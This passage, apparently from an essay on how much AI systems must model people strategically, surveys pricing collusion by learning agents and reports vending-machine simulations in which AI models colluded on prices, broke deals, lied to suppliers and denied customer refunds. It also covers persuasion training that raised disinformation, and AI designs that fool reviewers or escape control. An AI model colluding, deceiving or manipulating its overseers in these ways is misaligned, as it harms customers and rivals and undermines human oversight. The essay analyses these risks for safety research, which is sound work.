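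A player with excitable human partners would do better to predict them, which takes at least level 1 and perhaps level 2. She would also gain from influencing them, above all by agreeing on a rule before the game, which all the players in this game would want. In real supply chains, several shops may compete for scarce stock, which gives each a reason to order more than it needs in the hope of a larger share. Their interests are then mixed, and an inflated order is something like a bluff.

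In military supply, dealing with a deliberate enemy is central to the task. Some of the work is still ordinary logistics, such as calculating how much fuel the trucks will burn on the way. Even defense can start with geometry. British scientists in the Second World War recommended larger convoys, partly because the perimeter that escorts must guard grows more slowly than the number of ships inside it. With the same spacing, a convoy with four times as many ships has only about twice the perimeter.

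Wartime shipping planners face an enemy who moves in response to their defenses. When the United States began to run convoys along its east coast in 1942, German submarines went looking for unescorted ships in the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean. A planner who had estimated each route's danger from the previous month's sinkings would have sent ships toward the submarines.

Influence is also worth more here than in any of the other cases. The commander with two roads and one ambusher could hold her average loss to 7 by tossing a coin. She could instead broadcast a false message that the convoy will go south, and then send it north. She loses nothing if the ambusher believes her, and 10 if he sees through the trick and waits in the north. Lying therefore gives her a lower average loss than the coin as long as he believes the message more than three times in ten. To judge that, she has to know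 how he reads her messages, which takes both level 3 and influence modeling.

### Money, permission and adoption

Someone might accept these distinctions but object that no real project fits them. A bridge needs a budget and a permit before it carries traffic, and a drug can't cure anyone if doctors won't prescribe it. On this view, every valuable task involves some politics, so a system that can't handle politics can't do the task.

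The reply is that people can handle the politics while an AI does the core work. This worked at least sometimes in the mathematics of 2026. According to Klainerman, the Navier–Stokes result reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. People at OpenAI decided to spend that money. Other people chose the Yang–Mills committee, whose members argued with their colleagues about when to release the proof.

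Permission was also in dispute. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that mathematicians did not ask for the work, and that an advisory group had told AI companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models. Mathematicians may well refuse to build on results they consider illegitimate, which would make a proof less valuable to everyone. But a valid proof would still be valid, and a system could have written it without knowing about the dispute.

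This division of labor depends on what the people and the AI must exchange. It is easy when people can write down the question, let the AI work on it alone, and check the answer without trusting whoever produced it. Designing a bracket for given loads meets these conditions, and so does proving a theorem, although writing down the right theorem can be hard, as the Yang–Mills committee found. Routing vans also works, because last month's traffic is a fair guide to this month's.

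Giving an AI fixed inputs instead of having it model the people involved works badly when those people respond while the work is going on. Army officers could give their routing software a fixed danger for each road and tell it nothing about the enemy. The software would send every convoy down the safer road, and the ambusher would soon be waiting there. The officers could correct the figures every morning, or set the odds for the software to choose a road at random, but they would then be doing the strategic part themselves. Planners of a tram line would have to return to the residents after every draft. An AI could still do the technical work in such projects, but people would have to do much of the hard part.

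People also work slowly. The physicists announced on October 27 that they would not publish the Yang–Mills proof before checking it, and they needed most of a month to report on the first submission. Three weeks before that announcement, OpenAI had released hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts. A company that wants results accepted quickly has a growing reason to let AI write the explanations, trace the credit, answer the critics and apply for the next grant. The system doing the mathematics might then acquire a lot of strategic modeling, even though the core of the mathematics would require no more of it than before.

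The answers below are for the cores alone, with money, staff and computing power fixed.

| Core of the task | Does success depend on others' choices? | Do they respond? | Would influence over them help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | No | No | No |
| Finding a protein's shape | No | No | No |
| Choosing which research to do | Yes | Yes, as rivals also choose | Yes |
| Designing a part for given loads | No | No | No |
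| Planning a tram line or housing | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it may distort the goal |
| Routing delivery vans | Yes, mostly through traffic | Barely | A little |
| Ordering in the beer game | Yes | Yes | Yes, by agreeing on a rule |
| Supplying troops under attack | Yes | Yes, to do harm | Yes, including by deception |

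## Business competition, lobbying and election campaigns

A wheat farmer competes with thousands of other farmers but has no reason to think about any of them individually. His harvest is such a small part of the total crop that the price stays at $6 a bushel whatever he does. Economists call such a seller a price taker. He grows more wheat as long as one more bushel costs him less than $6 in fuel, fertilizer and labor. Other farmers affect his decision only through the market price, which doesn't change even if a neighbor doubles her acreage.

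The owners of two gas stations on opposite sides of a road have to watch each other more closely. Suppose each station earns $10,000 a week if both charge a high price and $7,000 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns $13,000 and the other earns $5,000. In any single week, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. But if the rival then matches the low price for two weeks, the station that cut first earns 13,000 + 7,000 + 7,000 = $27,000 over three weeks, when it could have earned $30,000 by keeping its price high. Its owner has to predict how the other owner will react, which is level 2 on the strawberry manager's scale.

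A firm may also have to predict who will enter its market. Suppose a newcomer is considering opening a second cinema in a town. The newcomer would gain $20,000 a year if the existing cinema shared the market, and lose $10,000 if the incumbent started a price war. The existing cinema would earn $50,000 by sharing and $30,000 by fighting, so its threat to fight is not credible. A newcomer who works this out will open.

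The existing cinema can change this by leasing a second hall, which costs $30,000 a year if it stands empty but pays for itself in a price war. Sharing the market would now leave the cinema only $20,000, so it would rather fight a price war, and the newcomer stays away. Alone in town, the cinema earns $70,000 after paying for the lease, which is more than it would earn by sharing without the hall. It may never use the hall, since it leased it only to change what the newcomer expects. This is influence modeling, a normal part of business.

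### Pricing programs that model nobody

The gas station owner keeps his price high because he foresees a price war. Software can also keep prices high without predicting anything about a rival. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing programs compete in a simulated market until their behavior settled. The programs could not communicate, and they started with no information about how the market worked and no instructions to cooperate.

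Each program used a method called Q-learning, which works from a table. Each row stood for one pair of prices that the two firms might have charged in the last round, and each column for one of the 15 prices that the program could charge next. Each of the 3,375 entries estimated how much profit, now and later, that choice would bring. After every round, the program corrected the entry it had just used:

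new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next row)

α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, which is below 1, sets how much later profit counts. The programs began by choosing prices at random, then chose the price with the highest estimate more and more often.

The pricing programs' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and about 85% of the way in one representative setting. If one program cut its price, the other cut its price too for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35 in the representative setting, which made the programs give much less weight to future profits, the 85% figure fell to 16%, as one would expect if the threat of punishment was keeping prices high.

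The program treats the other firm's last price as one more fact about the market, like the time of year, and nothing in its table represents a rival with aims. It gives price cuts a low estimate because poor rounds have tended to follow them. It therefore does a job at level 1 that people do at level 2. Someone who saw only the price history could easily think the program was modeling its opponent. This case supports Carlsmith's caution about inferring what an AI will need from how humans do a task.

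The programs learned very slowly, however. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but only if it already knew enough about its market to simulate it. Adding a third firm would also increase the number of entries in each table from 3,375 to 50,625. With three or four firms, prices still stayed well above the competitive level, though by less than with two.

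Language models learn to price much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar market. Each round, an agent read recent prices and profits along with its own notes, then set a price. Pairs of agents reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds.

Small changes in the instructions affected prices. Agents warned not to undermine profitability charged more than agents reminded that undercutting a competitor sells more, although both had the goal of long-run profit. The agents mentioned price wars in their notes, and further tests suggested that worry about price wars helped keep prices high.

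GPT-4 was trained on text about price wars before it set any prices, which probably explains much of how quickly it found good ones. A firm that wants good prices by next month therefore has a reason to buy a system trained on far more information about rivals than the job requires. This is Carlsmith's second reason for expecting APS systems, applied to a very small task.

Language models can also limit competition without fixing prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews evidence that firms run by language models with lasting memory can divide markets among themselves, each specializing in some of the goods, even without exchanging messages.

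### AI agents running vending machines

Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, has models run a whole small business, whereas a pricing program only sets a price. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent operates a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. In a multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete for customers.

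Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices after learning that they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

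GPT-5.6 Sol was in the position of the gas station owner, who earns most by charging less while the other station keeps its price high. It proposed the minimum price to change what its rivals would do, which required influence modeling as well as level 2. If the model planned from the start to break the agreement, it was working at level 3, because it was counting on the others to misread its offer. The report doesn't establish whether it did, since the model might also have proposed the minimum sincerely and abandoned it when sales fell.

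Models can also win honestly. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, GPT-5.5 won an earlier round against Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds to customers. Altman was praising his own company's product, but a clean win is still some evidence that skill in running the business can outweigh skill in deceiving people.

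Another report, *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, states that misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena than when a model runs its machine alone, and that the models knew they were in a simulation. Competition may be the cause, but the Arena also gives each agent others to collude with and a way to contact them. A model that knows the shop is simulated may also treat lying as part of the game, like bluffing in poker.

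### When other people's decisions are the product

If a gas station's rivals had fixed prices, its owner would still have gas to sell, tanks to fill and pumps to repair. A lobbyist would have almost nothing left to do if other people's decisions were fixed, because her whole job is to change them.

Suppose a lobbyist for solar firms needs five votes on a committee of nine. Four members support her bill, three oppose it and two are undecided. One of the undecided members worries about jobs in her district, and the other usually waits to see what the party leader wants. The lobbyist has to choose whom to approach, with what argument and through whom. A lobbyist for the gas industry is considering how to win over the same two members. If the solar lobbyist is seen having dinner with the party leader, the gas lobbyist will draw conclusions about her strategy.

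Not all lobbying is persuasion. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by giving them research, political intelligence and draft amendments. An estimate of how many jobs a solar subsidy would create is ordinary economics, and an AI could produce it without knowing who sits on the committee. But someone has to decide to estimate jobs, and the reason to do so is that the undecided member is worried about them.

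Election campaigns have changed voters' behavior using only simple models of voters. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008) describes an experiment in which Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer mailed several kinds of letter to randomly chosen households before a 2006 Michigan primary. One letter listed which of the recipient's neighbors had voted in the past and promised an updated list after the election. Turnout was 37.8% among people who got that letter and 29.7% among people who got no letter.

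A campaign could use this result knowing only that one letter raises the average more than another. It needn't predict what any particular household believes, so it can influence people while modeling them at level 1. Calvano's programs show that rivals can be influenced in the same way. A campaign that can test 50 letters and keep the best one might need very little insight into voters, but thinking of that letter took someone who understood how people feel when their neighbors are watching.

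The opposing campaign makes the job harder. If both sides send the letter, much of the advantage disappears, and one side may attack the other for shaming voters. A test on last year's voters doesn't show how this year's opponent will respond.

### Training a model to win over an audience

Language models can write the letters and learn from which ones work. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how this kind of learning affects a model's honesty. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

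The model wrote each pitch from a real product description, each campaign statement from a real candidate's biography, and each post from a news article. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 of these source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model wrote two messages about the same item, and 20 simulated people read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 20 people, each with a different personal background.

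El and Zou tried two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that message. *Text feedback* also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 audience members thought of the two messages. This trains influence modeling directly, because the model learns how its words affect particular listeners.

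Both methods made the messages somewhat more successful. Averaged over the two models, the trained versions won between 53% and 55% of contests against the untrained ones, depending on the task and the method. The largest gain was for Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of the time after text feedback. Qwen barely improved in sales. Modeling the audience in more detail helped little. In direct contests between the two methods, learning to predict the audience's thoughts added only 0.2 points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media.

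The sales results also held with human judges, at least for Llama. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), the judges said they would be more likely to buy after reading the trained model's pitch. The model scored a similar 55.9% with the simulated audience.

El and Zou then had another model, GPT-4o, check the messages for five kinds of harm. The figures are the percentage of messages with each kind of harm.

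| Harm | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
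| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rows show an increase under both methods. Some of the false statements were small and specific. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and a post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

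The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, from roughly 9 pitches in 1,024 to 15. The paper's abstract also pairs some gains and harms that come from different models, such as Llama's 4.9-point gain in elections and Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation. The abstract's social media figures both come from Qwen, whose posts gained 7.5 points after text feedback while their disinformation nearly tripled.

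Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter after the same training, even though its posts became more popular, so training a model to win over an audience doesn't always make it lie more. The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou used a second simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of personal history, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but campaign disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

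It is also unclear how much of the harm came from competition. El and Zou did not compare their models with ones trained similarly but without a contest, such as models that learned from randomly chosen messages or from one reader's ratings. Qwen's pitches became less accurate but sold hardly any better, which suggests at least some of the change came from the training itself.

Even if competition caused the whole effect, the experiment shows only pressure to model audiences, which is far from strategic awareness. Each model wrote one message, got no reply and had nothing to plan for afterward. A model could learn that listeners like a confident claim about silicone without representing what it might do with lasting power over them.

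Firms have an incentive to train models this way, and AI companies block only some such training. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election data but had no comparable rule against sales or social media data. Sellers may also increasingly write for AI agents that shop on people's behalf. *Institutional AI* cites work in which online platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, learned strategies that together exploited such agents' biases.

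### How far conversations with AI change political views

Two large trials from 2025 tested how well AI persuades people in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversation was 40% to 50% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and moved those who initially disagreed by about 26 points.

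The models' persuasiveness came mostly from how the researchers trained and instructed them. Training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%. Giving a model personal information about its listener added less than one point on average. The most successful approach was to make many factual claims. As this made models more persuasive, it also made them less accurate, and about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive setup were inaccurate.

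In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for election candidates. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use any.

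Even the smaller effects in the AI trials would impress a campaign. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect of ads and canvassing on people's choice of candidate was zero. But people in the AI trials had agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics with a machine, and they reported their views soon afterward. Voters in a real campaign can end the conversation, and they hear from the other side before election day.

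Both trials suggest that influence can depend less on understanding the individual than one might expect. A persuader who knows many arguments can do well while hardly adjusting to the listener. This is mixed evidence for the reassuring argument. An AI might persuade people without the detailed models of them that would make it resemble a campaign strategist, so removing those models wouldn't necessarily make it harmless. But a chatbot that answers one voter's objections doesn't do the rest of a campaign's work, such as choosing which voters to reach, anticipating the opponent's reply or deciding what its side should stand for.

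### The sceptics about strategic skill

Barak and Edelman (2022) doubt that AI will gain much from the strategic part of such work. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they argue that extra ability to process information helps less the further ahead one plans, because the world is too unpredictable. If so, people could use AI tools for short-term jobs and keep the long-term decisions for themselves without falling far behind an AI that made those decisions too.

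A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every month. A planner whose initial picture of the world is ten times as accurate as a rival's can forecast only a little over three months further ahead. If the picture is a hundred times as accurate, the advantage is still less than seven months.

But seeing three months ahead can be a large advantage in a competition. A store that knows in March what customers will want in June can order it before its rivals do. It can look ahead again in June, so it doesn't need to foresee the whole year to come out ahead every season. Similarly, a chess player who sees slightly further than her opponent will win most of their games, even if neither can see how a game will end. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore stronger against a machine that carries out one brilliant ten-year plan than against one that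 keeps making slightly better decisions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The persuasion trials don't really test the second prediction. Changing one's mind about a candidate is not clearly against one's interests, and neither trial shows AI beating skilled human persuaders at getting people to act against their interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that both predictions have already failed or soon will. Responding to a related worry in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialized. Both sides could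 be right on these points, since an ability that appears in experiments may take years to affect real campaigns, if it ever does.

Forecasting is a better test. The forecasting site Metaculus gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the history of this comparison.

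| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 94% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in April 2025, when the bots were doing badly. The contest is consistent with the prediction's literal wording, because the bots have caught up without pulling ahead. But if the prediction is read to mean that trained people would keep a clear lead, it was wrong within about a year.

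Other comparisons also put AI close to the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. An AI system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first, as of August 20.

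Four of the ten Metaculus professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten, so the skill is limited to a few carefully built systems. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, reports that on questions where forecasters were shown the market price, 442 of 527 scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. Copying the price would have worked about as well as any forecaster's method on those questions.

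Forecasting an election is also much easier than winning one. The forecaster only watches, so she can treat voters and candidates at level 1, as the strawberry manager treats shoppers. Typical questions in the spring contest, described in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Tesla's rivals would like to know how many vehicles it will deliver, but they would find it more useful to know how Tesla would respond if they cut their prices.

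That second kind of question is conditional, and AI has not yet shown that it can answer such questions as well as the first kind. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and would improve gradually.

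Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who uses it to make a decision. Suppose a campaign manager asks for her candidate's chance of winning if the campaign buys ads in the final week. Late ads raise any candidate's chance by 5 percentage points, from 20% to 25% for one who is behind and from 80% to 85% for one who is ahead. But 80% of the campaigns that buy late ads are behind, and 80% of those that don't are ahead. Campaigns that buy late ads therefore win 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 85 = 37% of the time, and the others win 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 68%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the manager could wrongly conclude from them that late ads would reduce her candidate's chance of winning.

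The manager needs a causal forecast, which compares two campaigns that differ only in the ads. In principle, an AI could make one by generating and answering many conditional questions that hold the candidate's position in the polls and other relevant facts fixed. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

Researchers can't rerun a real election to check what a different decision would have changed, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens across many replays. This can show whether an AI can predict the effects of a move within the game. But in a real campaign, a manager's opponent may have the same forecasting system and can use it to predict the manager's next move.

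## Whether an AI can be confined to science and engineering

An AI system can know far more than its task requires, just as a retired campaign manager who takes up carpentry still knows how to win an election. In the maze test, GPT-5.6 Sol only had to compare distances, but in the vending-machine simulation it proposed a minimum price to its rivals and then charged less. Watching it only in the maze would have revealed very little about what it could do in a market.

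The fact that some tasks need little strategic modeling therefore supports only the first premise of the reassuring argument. The second premise is that someone can build a system that does those tasks without having other capabilities. To do this, developers would have to control what the system learns, and researchers disagree about whether that is worth attempting.

### A transit design that looks good

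*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urges AI safety researchers to work more on systems without a human model, meaning any part that represents human preferences, judgments or behavior. Its main example is an advanced AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. The AI's owners first test it on data from an invented city, then on data from a much stranger one. The designs look sensible and come with supporting figures and arguments. The owners must then decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

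Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI's design more if the AI had no model of people. Such a design would probably look good because it was good, whereas an AI that can predict what reviewers like might have found a bad design that appeals to them.

Suppose the reviewers approve every good design. An AI with no model of humans produces 50 good designs and 50 bad ones, and 5 of the bad ones pass by chance. Of the 55 approved designs, 91% are good. A second AI also produces 50 good designs and 50 bad ones, but it knows the reviewers well enough to get 40 of the bad ones approved. Only 56% of its 90 approved designs are good, though its higher approval rate makes it seem the better designer.

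Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem as the loss of an independent audit. They compare the second AI to a student who prepares for a test by studying old tests. That student's score is weaker evidence of knowing the subject than the score of someone who studied the material. Leaving out the human model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If reviewers reject a design, engineers will adjust the AI and try again, which also favors designs that fool the reviewers. But this selection happens only when the engineers make a change, whereas an AI with a human model can take the reviewers into account every time it considers a design.

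They also argue that modeling people is very close to manipulating them. An AI that helps reviewers by pointing out what they have missed has to predict which flaws they tend to overlook, and an AI trying to hide a flaw needs the same prediction.

Programming errors can also do more harm in a system that knows what people care about. OpenAI once trained a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a bug reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only that, and its writing stayed fluent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. A similar error in a program that solved abstract puzzles would probably just have made it bad at puzzles.

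Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human models are hard to avoid. Without a human model, an AI needs someone to spell out what it should do, and explicit instructions usually leave out something people care about. For example, an AI told to minimize the average journey time might close the stops that slow the trains down. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who chose it. Human models may also be the best way to perform well at some tasks. And even with a machine that proves theorems perfectly, people would still have to work out how to use the theorems to make the world better.

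### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from these fields and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it was thinking about nothing else. The model would then know so little about people that it would be much less able to trick them.

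Hubinger doesn't think ignorance of people would be enough to make the model safe. The most capable STEM AIs would probably still have goals that put them at odds with people, since resources such as computing power help with almost any goal. A model that reasoned only about its assigned problems could also build another model that reasoned about more. If its developers asked it for a better theorem-prover, it might design one that studied the developers. They would therefore have to prevent the model from searching for plans internally, or limit any such search to the answer at hand. Hubinger hopes this would be easier without human models, because learning to model an agent makes a system more likely to become one.

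He also asks whether STEM AI could compete with other kinds of advanced AI on training cost and on the value of the finished system. The training cost was uncertain because in 2020 nobody knew whether hard scientific problems would be easier or harder for machine learning than tasks such as using language. As for value, a STEM AI couldn't do most of the jobs people want AI for, but cures for major diseases or advances in nanotechnology could be worth more than everything other advanced AI produced. They might also give the STEM AI's owner enough of a lead to invest heavily in making other kinds of AI safe.

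Unlike Hubinger's other proposals, STEM AI couldn't help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people want. That work requires thinking about people, and STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it never does. Its discoveries might make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger suggests using it to develop technologies that could help indirectly, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, but is unsure that this would work. A STEM AI could presumably also do the mathematical part of alignment research, such as proving that a program meets a specification, but people would still have to write the specification.

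### What a useful system has to know

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Kumar and Garrabrant that a useful system needs a great deal of information about what people want. He measured this information in bits, each of which answers a yes-or-no question and so halves the possibilities. Ten bits can pick out one of about a thousand tram routes, and 20 bits one of about a million combinations of route, timetable and fares. The most useful AI would obtain the most bits about people's wishes and interpret them correctly. Shah argued that such an AI would understand people well enough to raise all of Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns.

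This objection is much stronger for designing a transit system than for proving a theorem, because a theorem's formal statement already contains everything the prover needs to know about what people want.

Shah's point also changes the calculation about the reviewers. Suppose an AI with a human model understands passengers better and so produces 80 good designs out of 100, but gets 16 of its 20 bad ones approved. Then 83% of its approved designs are good, compared with 91% for the AI that knows nothing about people. A city that needs one design and can easily reject the rest should still prefer the second AI, if the good designs of both are equally good. But a company that needs a thousand small decisions a day, and can tolerate some bad ones, would rather have 80 good ones in every hundred than 50.

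Shah also doubted that developers would accept the loss of performance. He thought research on avoiding human models mattered mainly if one developer got far ahead of the rest, or if the world agreed not to build the most useful systems. Otherwise, he expected, somebody would build them, as in Carlsmith's example of flammable tables.

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the question again in 2021. Shah first argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and hardly on how people train it. Garrabrant replied that developers who want to supervise a system closely will judge its reasoning as well as its answers, and that those judgments reveal a lot about the people who make them. Shah came to agree, at least for physics. Close supervision would make little difference in sales or marketing, where the system has to know about people anyway. Supervising an AI's reasoning, one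 of the main ways to keep it under control, therefore makes it harder to keep the AI ignorant of people.

Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He now worried mostly that nobody would be able to tell if a system that models people started to manipulate them, and less that it would suddenly start to do so. He thought that with 20 years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a machine's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing thoughts that serve to help people from thoughts that serve to manipulate them. If a developer banned all thinking about people, inspectors might at least be able to check whether a system complied.

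Shah considered a STEM AI less risky than the alternatives if it was somewhat smarter than people, but far more frightening if it was vastly smarter. If it had goals, it might want more resources, start studying the outside world and discover people. It could then quickly learn about them and turn against them. Garrabrant didn't want to rely on such systems forever. An AI might stay ignorant of people long enough to do some useful science, but that ignorance is a poor basis for permanent safety.

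Shah and Garrabrant disagreed more about whether anyone could build a general STEM AI. Shah pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that a machine can do some superhuman science without modeling people. But he would have bet against training a system to reason well across the sciences without modeling people, because learning to reason from people is so much easier than rediscovering it through something like evolution. Garrabrant acknowledged that an evolution-like search could produce reasoning too alien for anyone to follow. He still thought it plausible that confining an AI to physics would make it significantly easier to align, and he wanted researchers to explore the approach because he wasn't satisfied with any of the others.

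### Removing goals and keeping the knowledge

Another proposal would let an AI learn about people but give it no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals, and that removing any one of these would prevent most of the danger. STEM AI limits intelligence by restricting what the system knows. Bengio and colleagues instead propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and can act only by giving probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain observations, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

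The Scientist AI would learn from human text, but it would treat most of that text as evidence about whoever wrote it. If a lobbyist's letter promises that a bill will create 5,000 jobs, the system records that the lobbyist made this claim and weighs whether it is true or the lobbyist is exaggerating to win a vote. Doing this well requires modeling people who are trying to influence their readers, which is level 3 on the strawberry manager's scale. The system is even designed to forecast what would happen if its own answer became public, which comes close to influence modeling. But it is supposed to have no preference about the outcome, and therefore no reason to choose an answer for its effects. In Carlsmith's terms, it would have most of the knowledge behind strategic awareness without the agentic planning that uses it.

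A Scientist AI understands people and other agents, so unlike a STEM AI, it could help with alignment research. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to do harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

But the knowledge is also available to anyone who uses the system. Bengio and colleagues warn that users could ask it for propaganda or for models of voter behavior. A campaign could ask how likely each of 50 letters was to win over an undecided voter, then send the best one. The campaign would supply the goal, so the system would need none of its own. Someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could screen out dangerous questions and answers, but say technical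 measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

It is also possible that training would produce a system with hidden goals by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this is unlikely if training compares predictions only with a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for what happens after someone uses them. Under their assumptions,

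probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If randomly initialized predictors were sorted, before any training, into groups with about the same error, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

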